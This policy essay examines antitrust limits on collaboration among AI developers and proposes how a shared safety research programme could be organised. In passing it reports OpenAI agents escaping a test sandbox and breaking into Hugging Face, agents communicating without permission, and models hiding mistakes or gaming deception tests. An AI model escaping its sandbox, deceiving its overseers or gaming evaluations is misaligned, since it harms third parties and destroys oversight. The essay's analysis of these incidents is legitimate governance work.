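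SAFA is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private, industry-funded body, but the law requires most brokers to belong to it, and a federal agency supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. SAFA would have no such law or supervisor behind it, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan failed when a draft executive order did not get enough support within the administration. According to 李, the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree among themselves first.

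Smaller competitors have reason to be suspicious of SAFA. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who would write them. SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models and need testing. If the tests are expensive, three rich companies could set a standard that a smaller one cannot afford to meet. The Forum has been open to a similar objection since 2023, but it only shares information, so a company loses much less by staying out.

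In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House that contained four safety commitments but no deadlines. The deadlines followed on 3 December, after the companies met the government's AI task force, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

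One purpose of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such unexpected access is a fair description of what went wrong at OpenAI. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An external auditor would still be an improvement for some companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety policies sometimes lacked truly independent audits and did not make clear who makes decisions.

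The three arrangements have different members:

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Planning SAFA | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| SpaceX | No | No | Yes |

Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had resisted a new regulator, were willing to sign the accord. That may have been because it lets each signatory write its own internal standards, which could result in six different sets. SAFA would have the harder job of getting competitors to accept the same set.

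Neither the accord nor SAFA, as its planners have described it, is a programme of joint research. A standard sets the test that every company's models must pass. Somebody has to find out first whether the test works, and a standard adopted too early can give people unwarranted confidence in a method. Before July 2026, a sensible standard for cybersecurity tests might have required a sandbox without internet access and a controlled supply of software. OpenAI had both and had checked them, but its agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the software store.

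The carmakers in PROMETHEUS planned to simulate and test cooperative driving before they asked anyone to adopt a standard for it. AI developers have set up bodies to exchange warnings and are planning one to write rules. For the research that comes between warnings and rules, they share little except the AI Safety Fund, which pays outsiders to do the work.

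## When does shared safety research become illegal collusion?

Carmakers have twice got into trouble with the authorities over joint work on cleaner engines. American companies cooperated on reducing smog in the 1950s and 1960s, and German companies held technical meetings about diesel exhaust from 2009 to 2014. In both cases the authorities objected to agreements not to outdo one another, rather than to price fixing. The German companies admitted making such an agreement, but the American companies never did.

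### The American smog case

After scientists linked Los Angeles smog to car exhaust, American carmakers began working on the problem together in 1953 through their trade association. In 1955 they agreed to share their pollution-control patents with one another royalty-free. This looked like a sensible research consortium, because no single company had much reason to pay for cleaner air.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association and four carmakers: General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had agreed not to compete in the field, to install new equipment only on a date they all accepted, to assess outsiders' patents jointly and to limit publicity about their own progress. Under such an agreement, a company that developed a better device would gain no lead from it, and an outside inventor would in effect have only one customer.

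One device in the case sent gases that leaked past an engine's pistons back into the engine to be burned. The carmakers installed it on cars for California starting with the 1961 models. According to the department, they could have installed it in the rest of the country on the 1962 models but agreed to wait until the 1963 models.

The department also alleged that in early 1964 the companies agreed to tell California that they could not control exhaust gases before the 1967 models. That June, the state approved four devices from outside manufacturers, which under state law made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment. They may simply have worked faster under pressure, but their change of mind suggests that competition from outsiders led them to offer exhaust controls after a decade of joint research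 had failed to do so.

The companies settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether they had conspired. The settlement required them to license the shared patents free of charge to anyone who asked. It also barred them from agreeing on when to install pollution controls and from exchanging confidential technical information about them, so it ended much of the joint research as well as the alleged delay.

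The carmakers allegedly agreed on when each of them was allowed to act. Aviation's safety team has a similar-sounding principle that its members don't compete over safety, but an airline that learns of a hazard from the team can act on it the same day.

### The German exhaust case

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Carmakers can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Injecting more makes the exhaust cleaner, up to a point, but the driver then has to refill the AdBlue tank more often.

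Suppose a car meets the legal emissions limit using one litre of exhaust-cleaning fluid per 1,000 kilometres. A 16-litre tank lasts 16,000 kilometres. If the manufacturer raises the dose by half to clean the exhaust better, the tank lasts only about 10,700. A rival with a bigger tank could offer cleaner exhaust and fewer refills, so tank size limits how far a company can compete on pollution.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, settled such details in regular technical meetings between June 2009 and October 2014. They agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption and exchanged sensitive information. Each company could then be confident that the others would not clean exhaust much better than the law required.

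Daimler revealed the arrangement to the European Commission, which searched the companies' offices in 2017. All the companies admitted taking part. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, while Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines by a fifth.

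The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable. They could standardise the filler neck of the tank, discuss quality standards for AdBlue and develop a software platform for controlling the dose. This cooperation helped each company build a working system but left each to decide how well that system should clean the exhaust. The companies broke the law by agreeing on a level of cleaning performance, even though that level was itself legal.

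These companies had worked together in PROMETHEUS. Engineers who meet for years on shared technical problems can move from lawful research agreements to illegal collusion in the same meetings and under the same agenda.

### The law that allows joint research

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any contract, so courts use two methods to decide which agreements are illegal. They condemn price-fixing and a few similar practices *per se*, which means without considering any justification. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, under which they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

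Companies planning joint research used to worry that a court might judge their project by the wrong method. A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case receives three times the damages suffered, so even a small risk could outweigh a project's value. In 1984, Congress feared Japanese competition and responded to the companies' worry by passing what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. SEMATECH, the chipmakers' consortium, used the act.

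The act protects a research venture in two ways. Courts must judge the venture by the rule of reason, whether or not the partners have told anyone about it. If the partners also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages. On a loss of $100 million, the partners would pay $100 million plus interest and costs, instead of $300 million. The government publishes the notice, which names the partners and describes the venture's purpose.

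Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk, an American research centre, thinks that well-designed AI safety projects could qualify. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. It does not cover agreements to restrict output. The act would therefore have protected the smog research but not an agreement on when to install the resulting devices.

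European law has a similar effect but works differently. The treaty bans agreements that restrict competition but allows exceptions for those that bring enough benefit, and the Commission can exempt a whole class of agreements in advance. Its exemption for joint research took effect in March 1985, just before PROMETHEUS began. Rivals qualified only if together they made no more than 20 per cent of the products that the research might improve or replace.

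The PROMETHEUS carmakers made far more than 20 per cent of Europe's cars. But the Commission considered that research which stopped short of industrial application did not usually restrict competition, and so needed no exemption. This gave the partners a strong legal reason to keep their work pre-competitive.

The current European exemption, from 2023, raises the limit to 25 per cent and requires that every partner have full access to the final results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the Commission's reasoning that joint research is most useful if the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". Partners that exceed the limit can still collaborate legally, but they have to judge for themselves whether the benefits justify the agreement, and a court or the Commission may later disagree. The leading AI developers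 would almost certainly exceed the limit.

### Four things AI developers might agree to do

The two car cases and the research laws suggest which acts carry legal risk for AI developers. The table is a judgement about how an American court would probably see each act, and the details of a real agreement could change the answer.

| Act | What each company still decides alone | What could make it illegal | Likely treatment |
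|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a flaw | Whether, how and when to fix it | The talk turns to prices or product plans | Rule of reason; very probably lawful |
| Running joint tests | What to build and release | Rivals learn one another's plans from unreleased models | Rule of reason; reduced damages after notice |
| Agreeing on release standards | How far to exceed the standard | The standard becomes a maximum or shuts out small rivals | Rule of reason if it is a genuine minimum |
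| Agreeing to slow down | Little that affects the pace of progress | The agreement itself restricts output | Possibly illegal *per se* |

If Anthropic tells Google about a jailbreak, Google can choose its own fix and learns almost nothing about Anthropic's next product. A 2015 American law exempts companies that exchange information about cybersecurity threats from antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this exemption covers research shared between AI developers, but does not think they should rely on it.

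Joint tests are the kind of research Congress wanted to protect. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been a reason, but commercial secrecy explains the choice just as well. A neutral tester could reduce both problems by telling the companies which safeguards had failed without revealing what a model could do or when it would go on sale.

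Release standards need more care. A rule that no company will release a model until it has passed a certain test sets a minimum, and any company can do more. The German carmakers agreed, in effect, not to exceed the legal minimum. AI developers would repeat the smog case, as the department described it, if they agreed to introduce a new safeguard only once everyone was ready. That would leave the public exposed to a danger that the fastest company could already have removed, though it might seem fair to the slowest.

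Standards can also exclude competitors. Since 2004, American law has given standards bodies the same protection from triple damages as research ventures, but the protection does not cover the companies that take part. To qualify, a body must be open, balance different interests and hear appeals. SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would have trouble qualifying if those three wrote its rules alone.

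### Why an agreed slowdown is different

An agreement to slow down differs from the other three because the restriction is its purpose. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone found a way to control the danger.

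The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides for itself whether to pause its work, there is no agreement to prosecute, but the companies have little reason to trust that their rivals will pause too. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work. A formal agreement among the companies carries the greatest risk. The features that would make it effective, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed.

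Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. An American engineering association banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was dangerous in their profession.

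Felstead thinks AI might get more sympathy, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. Smog also harmed people who had bought nothing, but competition would probably have helped them by bringing pollution controls to market sooner. With AI, the fear is that competition creates the danger by pushing companies to release models before they understand them. If that is right, the car cases are a good guide to agreements about safeguards but a poorer guide to agreements about pace. A judge would still have to apply a law that doesn't distinguish between the two.

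OpenAI has publicly promised something close to an agreed pause. Its charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AI as capable as people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could decide by itself to stop competing, but as Felstead observes, it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Carrying out the promise would therefore probably require an agreement to reduce competition. He adds that the charter is too vague for anyone to say when it would apply.

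### Amodei's waiver and the Banks–Schiff bill

The legal question became a public dispute in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the American government to help rival developers coordinate. The government would not have to join their talks, he wrote, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said he did not expect to need a waiver. He pointed to airlines, which are allowed to share sensitive information for safety reasons (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

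Altman and Amodei may have meant different things. OpenAI could lawfully exchange test results without a waiver, but promising to train its next model more slowly if Anthropic did the same would be far riskier.

A bill to exempt both kinds of cooperation already existed. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced it on 23 July, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House of Representatives the same day. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presented the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and mentioned "distillation", in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The bill's text covers much more than espionage and distillation.

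The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) defines six kinds of risk. They include theft by hostile countries, help with making weapons, the failure of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these. The act would let companies exchange information about such risks in good faith and give one another software, hardware, data and staff. That would cover most of what a joint laboratory needs, but not research on more ordinary harms, such as biased hiring decisions.

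The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. They would first have to send the Justice Department written notice of the particular risk and the scope of the restriction. The department would not have to approve the restriction, and the bill sets no waiting period and no limit on how long a delay could last.

Several conditions protect competition. Reducing the risk must be the companies' "exclusive purpose", so only an insubstantial part of what they do may serve another aim. If someone sues, the companies must prove they met this test. A company that receives information must have internal controls to prevent its use for other purposes. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the agreement was likely to increase the overall risk.

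The bill has two weak points. First, its explicit ban on price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts covers exchanges of information but not agreed delays, so a small competitor harmed by a delay would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose test. Second, the notices would be secret and officials could not choose to release them, although notices under the research act are public. Secrecy makes sense for a description of how a model could help build a weapon, but less sense for the fact that several companies have agreed to hold back their products, which customers and competitors would need to know in order to object.

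*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google, trade associations and the advocacy group Encode AI among the bill's supporters. The July bill goes further on delays than an earlier proposal by Bob Latta, the Republican who led the House bill. That proposal, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, exempted exchanges of information for coordinating strategies to delay AI, while the July bill also exempts agreements to delay it.

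### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to improve their models more slowly. They want to represent all paying subscribers, and they seek triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

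Antitrust plaintiffs usually look for secret emails or an inside witness, but almost all the evidence in this case is public, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The subscribers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably within the day. The subscribers also cite a statement that senior staff at several companies signed in July, and Lehane's confirmation that three of the companies had been working together for weeks.

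They even use the request for a waiver as evidence, arguing that a company would not ask for permission unless it knew it was coordinating. If courts accept that argument, asking the government whether a plan is legal will itself be dangerous, and careful companies will have the most incriminating records.

According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the subscribers say they lost money because they pay for a stream of improvements and get less for the same price if developers agree to slow progress. They do not claim that prices rose. If slower progress made a $20 monthly subscription worth $18, the overcharge would be $2 a month, and triple damages would be $6 a month for each subscriber. But the subscribers concede that the alleged agreement was too recent to have affected any product, so nobody can yet measure the overcharge, if any.

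The evidence of an agreement also looks weak. Agreeing with an opinion does not commit anyone to act on it. Altman did commit OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, but as Amodei explained in his second essay, that step was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which does not require anyone to slow down. Only the second step concerned the pace of development, and it gave governments a role. The private talks could matter more, because a court might order the companies to disclose what they discussed.

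The subscribers do not dispute that AI is dangerous, and their lead lawyer told the Associated Press that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may lobby for regulation or an exemption. On that view, Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model was lawful if it was as independent as the company says. The court scheduled its first case conference for 23 December 2026.

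### Exemption, guidance or neither?

Supporters of an exemption argue mainly that the fear of lawsuits deters companies from collaborating. A company that expects to win an antitrust case may still prefer to avoid years of litigation, and Felstead notes that state attorneys general can sue even if the federal authorities decide not to. Just Security, a national security law website, published an article supporting the Banks–Schiff bill and arguing that legal uncertainty also prevents developers from acting together against distillation. The lawsuit strengthens the supporters' argument because it came within a week of a public essay.

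Examples of safety research that the law has stopped are harder to find. Anthropic told an American government agency in 2024 that companies needed guidance on what cooperation the law allows, but it has since exchanged information about flaws with its rivals through the Frontier Model Forum and tested OpenAI's models. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can legally do more safety work together than the argument over an antitrust waiver suggests.

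Felstead would keep any exemption narrow. He proposes that Congress either extend the 2015 cybersecurity exemption to AI risks or amend the research act to permit output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk. These restrictions would have a time limit, and the process would be transparent and open to review. This would fill two of the gaps in the Banks–Schiff bill, which has no time limit and requires no public notice.

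The Justice Department and the FTC could issue new guidelines without Congress. Their 2000 guidelines described cooperation between competitors that they would not normally challenge, but the agencies withdrew that document in December 2024. By July 2026 they were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A group of developers could also describe a particular project to the Justice Department and ask for a business review, a letter stating whether the department intends to object.

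In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow down for safety's sake need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that the most common answer was that they need no exemption, but that guidance would be useful. One expert warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because officials can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one would have accepted an exemption.

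The answers are anonymous, and the Chamber does not report how many people replied, so they are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is. The experts also disagreed about the law. Some were confident that the rule of reason could deal with a slowdown, while one thought that the engineers' case might prevent a court from weighing safety against competition.

Guidance shows companies how the federal authorities will act, but it does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers from suing. It would still be enough for most joint research, where such a suit would have little chance of success and the research act already reduces the damages. But an agreed slowdown is too risky for a company to undertake with only a favorable letter from the authorities.

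Other critics, like Gomez of Cohere, think the companies want protection from competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time were seeking barriers to entry, and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious". Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant the exemption. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

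Ferguson's view matters most because a waiver without a new law would depend partly on his agency. But he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may be more open to guidance than his remarks about exemptions suggest.

The companies' market position makes these suspicions somewhat more plausible. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. A leader gains if everyone else stops trying to overtake it. In the spillover model, too, two firms can raise their profits by agreeing not to outdo each other, even when this leaves their customers worse off.

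But a motive does not prove that the danger is false, and the suspicion is more plausible for some requests than for others. A company gains little market power by telling its rivals about a jailbreak or testing their safeguards, but it could gain a great deal by agreeing with them on when each company may release its next model.

Congress could also require developers to slow down. Felstead writes that if a law required them to stop work on any model that passed a certain danger threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei calls for legislation of this kind in his second essay. Large companies might still shape such a law to suit themselves, as Ferguson fears, but they would have to do so in front of legislators and competitors rather than in a private meeting.

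## How could a shared AI safety research programme be organised?

Rival developers could pay into a common fund for outside researchers, build a shared laboratory, or, as the carmakers did, divide the work among their own teams and universities. Common funds already exist on a small scale, but a shared laboratory has so far only been proposed.

### The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began with £15 million from backers that included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. OpenAI later added £5.6 million, Microsoft also joined, and the total reached £27 million. Several competitors now pay into the same fund, although Google and Meta are not among its listed backers.

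The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose the first projects. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won between £50,000 and £1 million each, and the programme can also offer them computing power and advice from the institute's researchers. About one application in 13 succeeded, so there would probably be plenty of good work for a larger fund to support, even if many of the rejected proposals were weak.

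One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is designing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both parts use ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Another grant supports economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives affect AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. These grants are the closest thing AI has to PRO-ART, the basic research sub-project on artificial intelligence in PROMETHEUS, except that a public body selects the projects.

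Its weakness is that the funding is too unpredictable for a researcher to plan a five-year project around. When the institute announced the grants, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. It now says on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The smaller AI Safety Fund lost its independent manager, the Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The industry's own Frontier Model Forum then took over. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent problems. There is no evidence that the Forum has favoured its members, but its members now control a fund for independent research on models like their own.

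### What would a "CERN for AI" do?

Many people have proposed an organisation for AI similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. Chatham House recounts that leading scientists, including Niels Bohr, lobbied governments for CERN after the Second World War, and that it opened as a joint European organisation in 1954. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. He said "I think so", and that he had always hoped developers would "maybe collaborate, you know, in a scientific way" as they neared human-level AI, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

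Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ widely. A comment under the online essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a Simon Institute count of 14 proposals and three existing projects that use the label. Some people mean a public alternative to commercial developers, and others mean an institute that tests models, a source of computing power for Europe, or a joint project to build the most capable models.

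The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes the most ambitious version. One facility would carry out all frontier training, an international agency would monitor compliance, and only countries that accepted its rules could import large numbers of AI chips. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, also favours combining frontier projects, but he admits in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the idea has a low "policy readiness level" because nobody has a detailed plan that suits the companies and countries involved.

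European proposals focus more on who would be in charge. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the think tank CFG, would leave control with the member countries and add two independent expert boards, one to keep the work aligned with its mission and one to advise on scaling and deployment. According to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens want a single European research centre with CERN's independence and stability, and they warn against diluting the idea. They have some reason to worry, because Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reports that the European Commission's president invoked CERN when she announced investment in "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, and that Switzerland, where CERN is based, might not be able to take full part.

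CERN is a poor model for rival companies because its members do not sell particle physics. A joint project to build frontier models would require developers to give up the product they compete on, which PROMETHEUS never asked of the carmakers. Large international laboratories can also be slow. ITER, the international fusion project, is nine years behind schedule, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

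A more modest laboratory might work if it provided something that no developer could offer its rivals. It could, for example, be a secure place where outsiders test unreleased models without being able to copy them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists secure infrastructure of this kind among the things researchers still need to develop.

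### How much trust does cooperation need?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) asks when competing developers will invest properly in safety. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper compares what a company gains when it and its rival both invest, when neither does, when only it invests, and when only its rival does.

Suppose a company values the outcome at 10 if both invest and at 4 if neither does. If it invests alone it gets 0, and if it neglects safety while its rival invests it gets 8. Let *p* be the probability that the rival invests. Investing is the better choice when

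10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) > 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

So the company must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will invest. If joint research gave the company useful safety results even when its rival did not invest, so that investing alone was worth 3 instead of 0, that threshold would fall to one-third. But if neglecting safety while the rival invests were worth 11, investing would be the worse choice however sure the company was.

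This explains why Askell and colleagues recommend shared research as one of four strategies. The others are to correct mistaken beliefs about rivals' interests, open more of AI development to outside oversight, and reward high safety standards. Their suggestions for joint work include common benchmarks, datasets for safety research and methods for proving mathematically what a system can do. They acknowledge that companies may struggle to separate research results and code from their product plans.

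In the model, companies either cooperate fully or not at all, but a real company can contribute a little, which makes it easier to begin. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies open up in stages, so that none has much to gain by cheating at any one stage. A shared programme should therefore start with work that companies lose little by contributing and that is still useful if a rival gives nothing back.

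### Sorting four research topics: an illustration

The following hypothetical example shows how a programme might choose its topics. For each topic, the programme would consider whether rivals need a common result, whether the result gives a product advantage, and whether it could help someone misuse AI.

| Topic | Do rivals need a common result? | Does it give a product advantage? | Could it help misuse? | Assignment |
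|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident format | Yes | Hardly any | The format no, some reports yes | Joint industrial work |
| Tests for deception | Partly | Little | Somewhat | Independently run basic research |
| Interpretability tools | No | Some | Somewhat | Independently run basic research |
| New training method | No | Often a large one | Possibly | No sharing by default |

An incident format sets out what a developer records when a model misbehaves: the model's task, what it had access to, what it did and who noticed. Suppose two developers measure how often their agents communicate without permission. One counts the messages and reports 5,000, and the other counts the test runs in which this happened and reports 40. Nobody can tell from these figures which developer has the bigger problem. Developers therefore need a common format, just as carmakers need a common specification for their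 cars to communicate. The companies know their own records best, so their engineers should write the format together. They could publish it but keep reports of unrepaired flaws confidential.

Tests for deception check whether a model misleads its users or developers, for example by hiding a mistake and saying the work is finished. Developers need comparable results, but they do not all need to use the same test. If they relied on a single test, they might all miss the same problem because of its blind spots. Developers also have an interest in good scores. Song and colleagues advise keeping test materials secure and up to date so that developers cannot game them. University groups or specialist evaluators should therefore design several tests and keep the questions from developers. The companies can agree on a common reporting standard once the tests have proved reliable.

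Interpretability tools resemble distance-keeping cruise control, because each developer can use whatever works best on its own model, and competing approaches are useful. They may also help a company improve its product, or help an attacker find and disable a safeguard. Independent researchers could develop the tools on open models and publish the general methods, while each developer applies them privately to its own systems.

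New training methods are the hardest to share. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. The method was meant to make models safer, but it also made them perform better. A company that had to hand over such methods would have good reason not to join the programme, or to keep its best researchers out of it.

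Under "no sharing by default", the most effective safety method might stay inside one company, though that company could still decide to give it away. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Americans benefited if Soviet weapons were safer too, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. A developer with a comparable safeguard should likewise consider whether it gains if a rival's model is safer, and whether it can explain the method without making that model more capable.

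Some of these assignments could change. If deception tests became part of a law, for instance, developers would need a common version sooner.

### The steering committee and outsiders

A workable steering committee might have nine members: four from developers, three independent scientists or evaluators, and two people who represent the public. Developers would be the largest group but would not have a majority. Joint industrial work would also need the agreement of the companies taking part, because the committee could not make a company install something it does not want. For legal reasons, a neutral chair should keep prices, product plans and release dates off the agenda.

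The carmakers in PROMETHEUS managed to agree on a plan covering seven sub-projects, which supports keeping the group small. But they later wanted suppliers more closely involved, which suggests that membership shouldn't be limited to competing companies. Specialist evaluators play a similar part in AI to the carmakers' suppliers, so they should be included too.

The other seven members of a nine-person committee could outvote two public representatives, so it would be better to give the representatives control of part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for research that need not benefit any developer. They could use it to study how AI agents harm organisations that have never bought the product, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The main reason for this rule is the pedestrian dispute in PROMETHEUS, which showed that public money alone does not guarantee that anyone will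 represent outsiders. The representatives should come from groups likely to be harmed, such as hospitals or the people who maintain widely used software, and not only from ministries that also promote the AI industry.

### Who should control funding at mid-term?

To avoid a change of course like the one in the Swedish branch of PROMETHEUS, a shared programme should separate the mid-term review from the power to withhold payment.

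Suppose five developers each promise $20 million a year for five years. If they pay annually, a company that dislikes the findings after two years can withhold its remaining $60 million. It couldn't do this if each company paid the full amount into an independent trust at the start. Few companies would agree to that, so a reasonable compromise is to keep two years' funding in the trust at all times. If a company then stopped paying, researchers would have two years to find another sponsor.

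Independent scientists should conduct the review. They could end a failing project or move its money to a better one, but could not return the money to the companies. They need this flexibility because a five-year plan in this field may be out of date after a year. The trust should also name a replacement manager in advance, so that control of it does not pass to an industry body by accident, as happened with the AI Safety Fund.

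Joint industrial work does not need this protection. A shared format for incident reports might take six months to write, and the companies can pay for it as they go. The example of PROMETHEUS, which had separate budgets, supports funding industrial work this way but is a warning against funding basic research the same way.

### Who owns the results, and who can join or leave?

PROMETHEUS offers little guidance on ownership, since the partners' rules on joint inventions are unknown. It does show that university researchers can publish while working with rival companies. In an AI programme, each company should keep the technology it brings, and universities should own the results of their basic research. Anyone, including non-members, should be able to use the results of joint industrial work free of charge, because a safety standard does more good when more companies adopt it.

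Developers would need a chance to check a paper before publication. They might have 30 days to ask the researchers to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. An independent reviewer should settle any dispute, and should not allow a finding to be removed just because it embarrasses a developer.

Any developer that meets published conditions should be able to join without its competitors' consent. EUREKA's rules let existing partners refuse a newcomer, which is a poor model if the members may also write standards for the whole industry. Fees should rise with revenue and have a low minimum, because SEMATECH's fees kept some smaller chipmakers out. A member that leaves could keep using the results it already has, but would receive no new confidential reports and could not take back money already in the trust.

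Researchers also need to be able to carry on if a developer leaves, as Dickmanns's group could have done with its own car and software. An AI programme should therefore have its own computers and copies of open models. These could not fully replace access to a frontier model, but they would allow some projects to continue if a company helping them left.

### A demonstration that could fail

PROMETHEUS's demonstrations in Turin and Paris suggest that a shared AI safety programme should also hold a public demonstration on a fixed date. But the PROMETHEUS researchers largely chose the conditions for theirs, and AI developers could easily arrange an equally flattering display.

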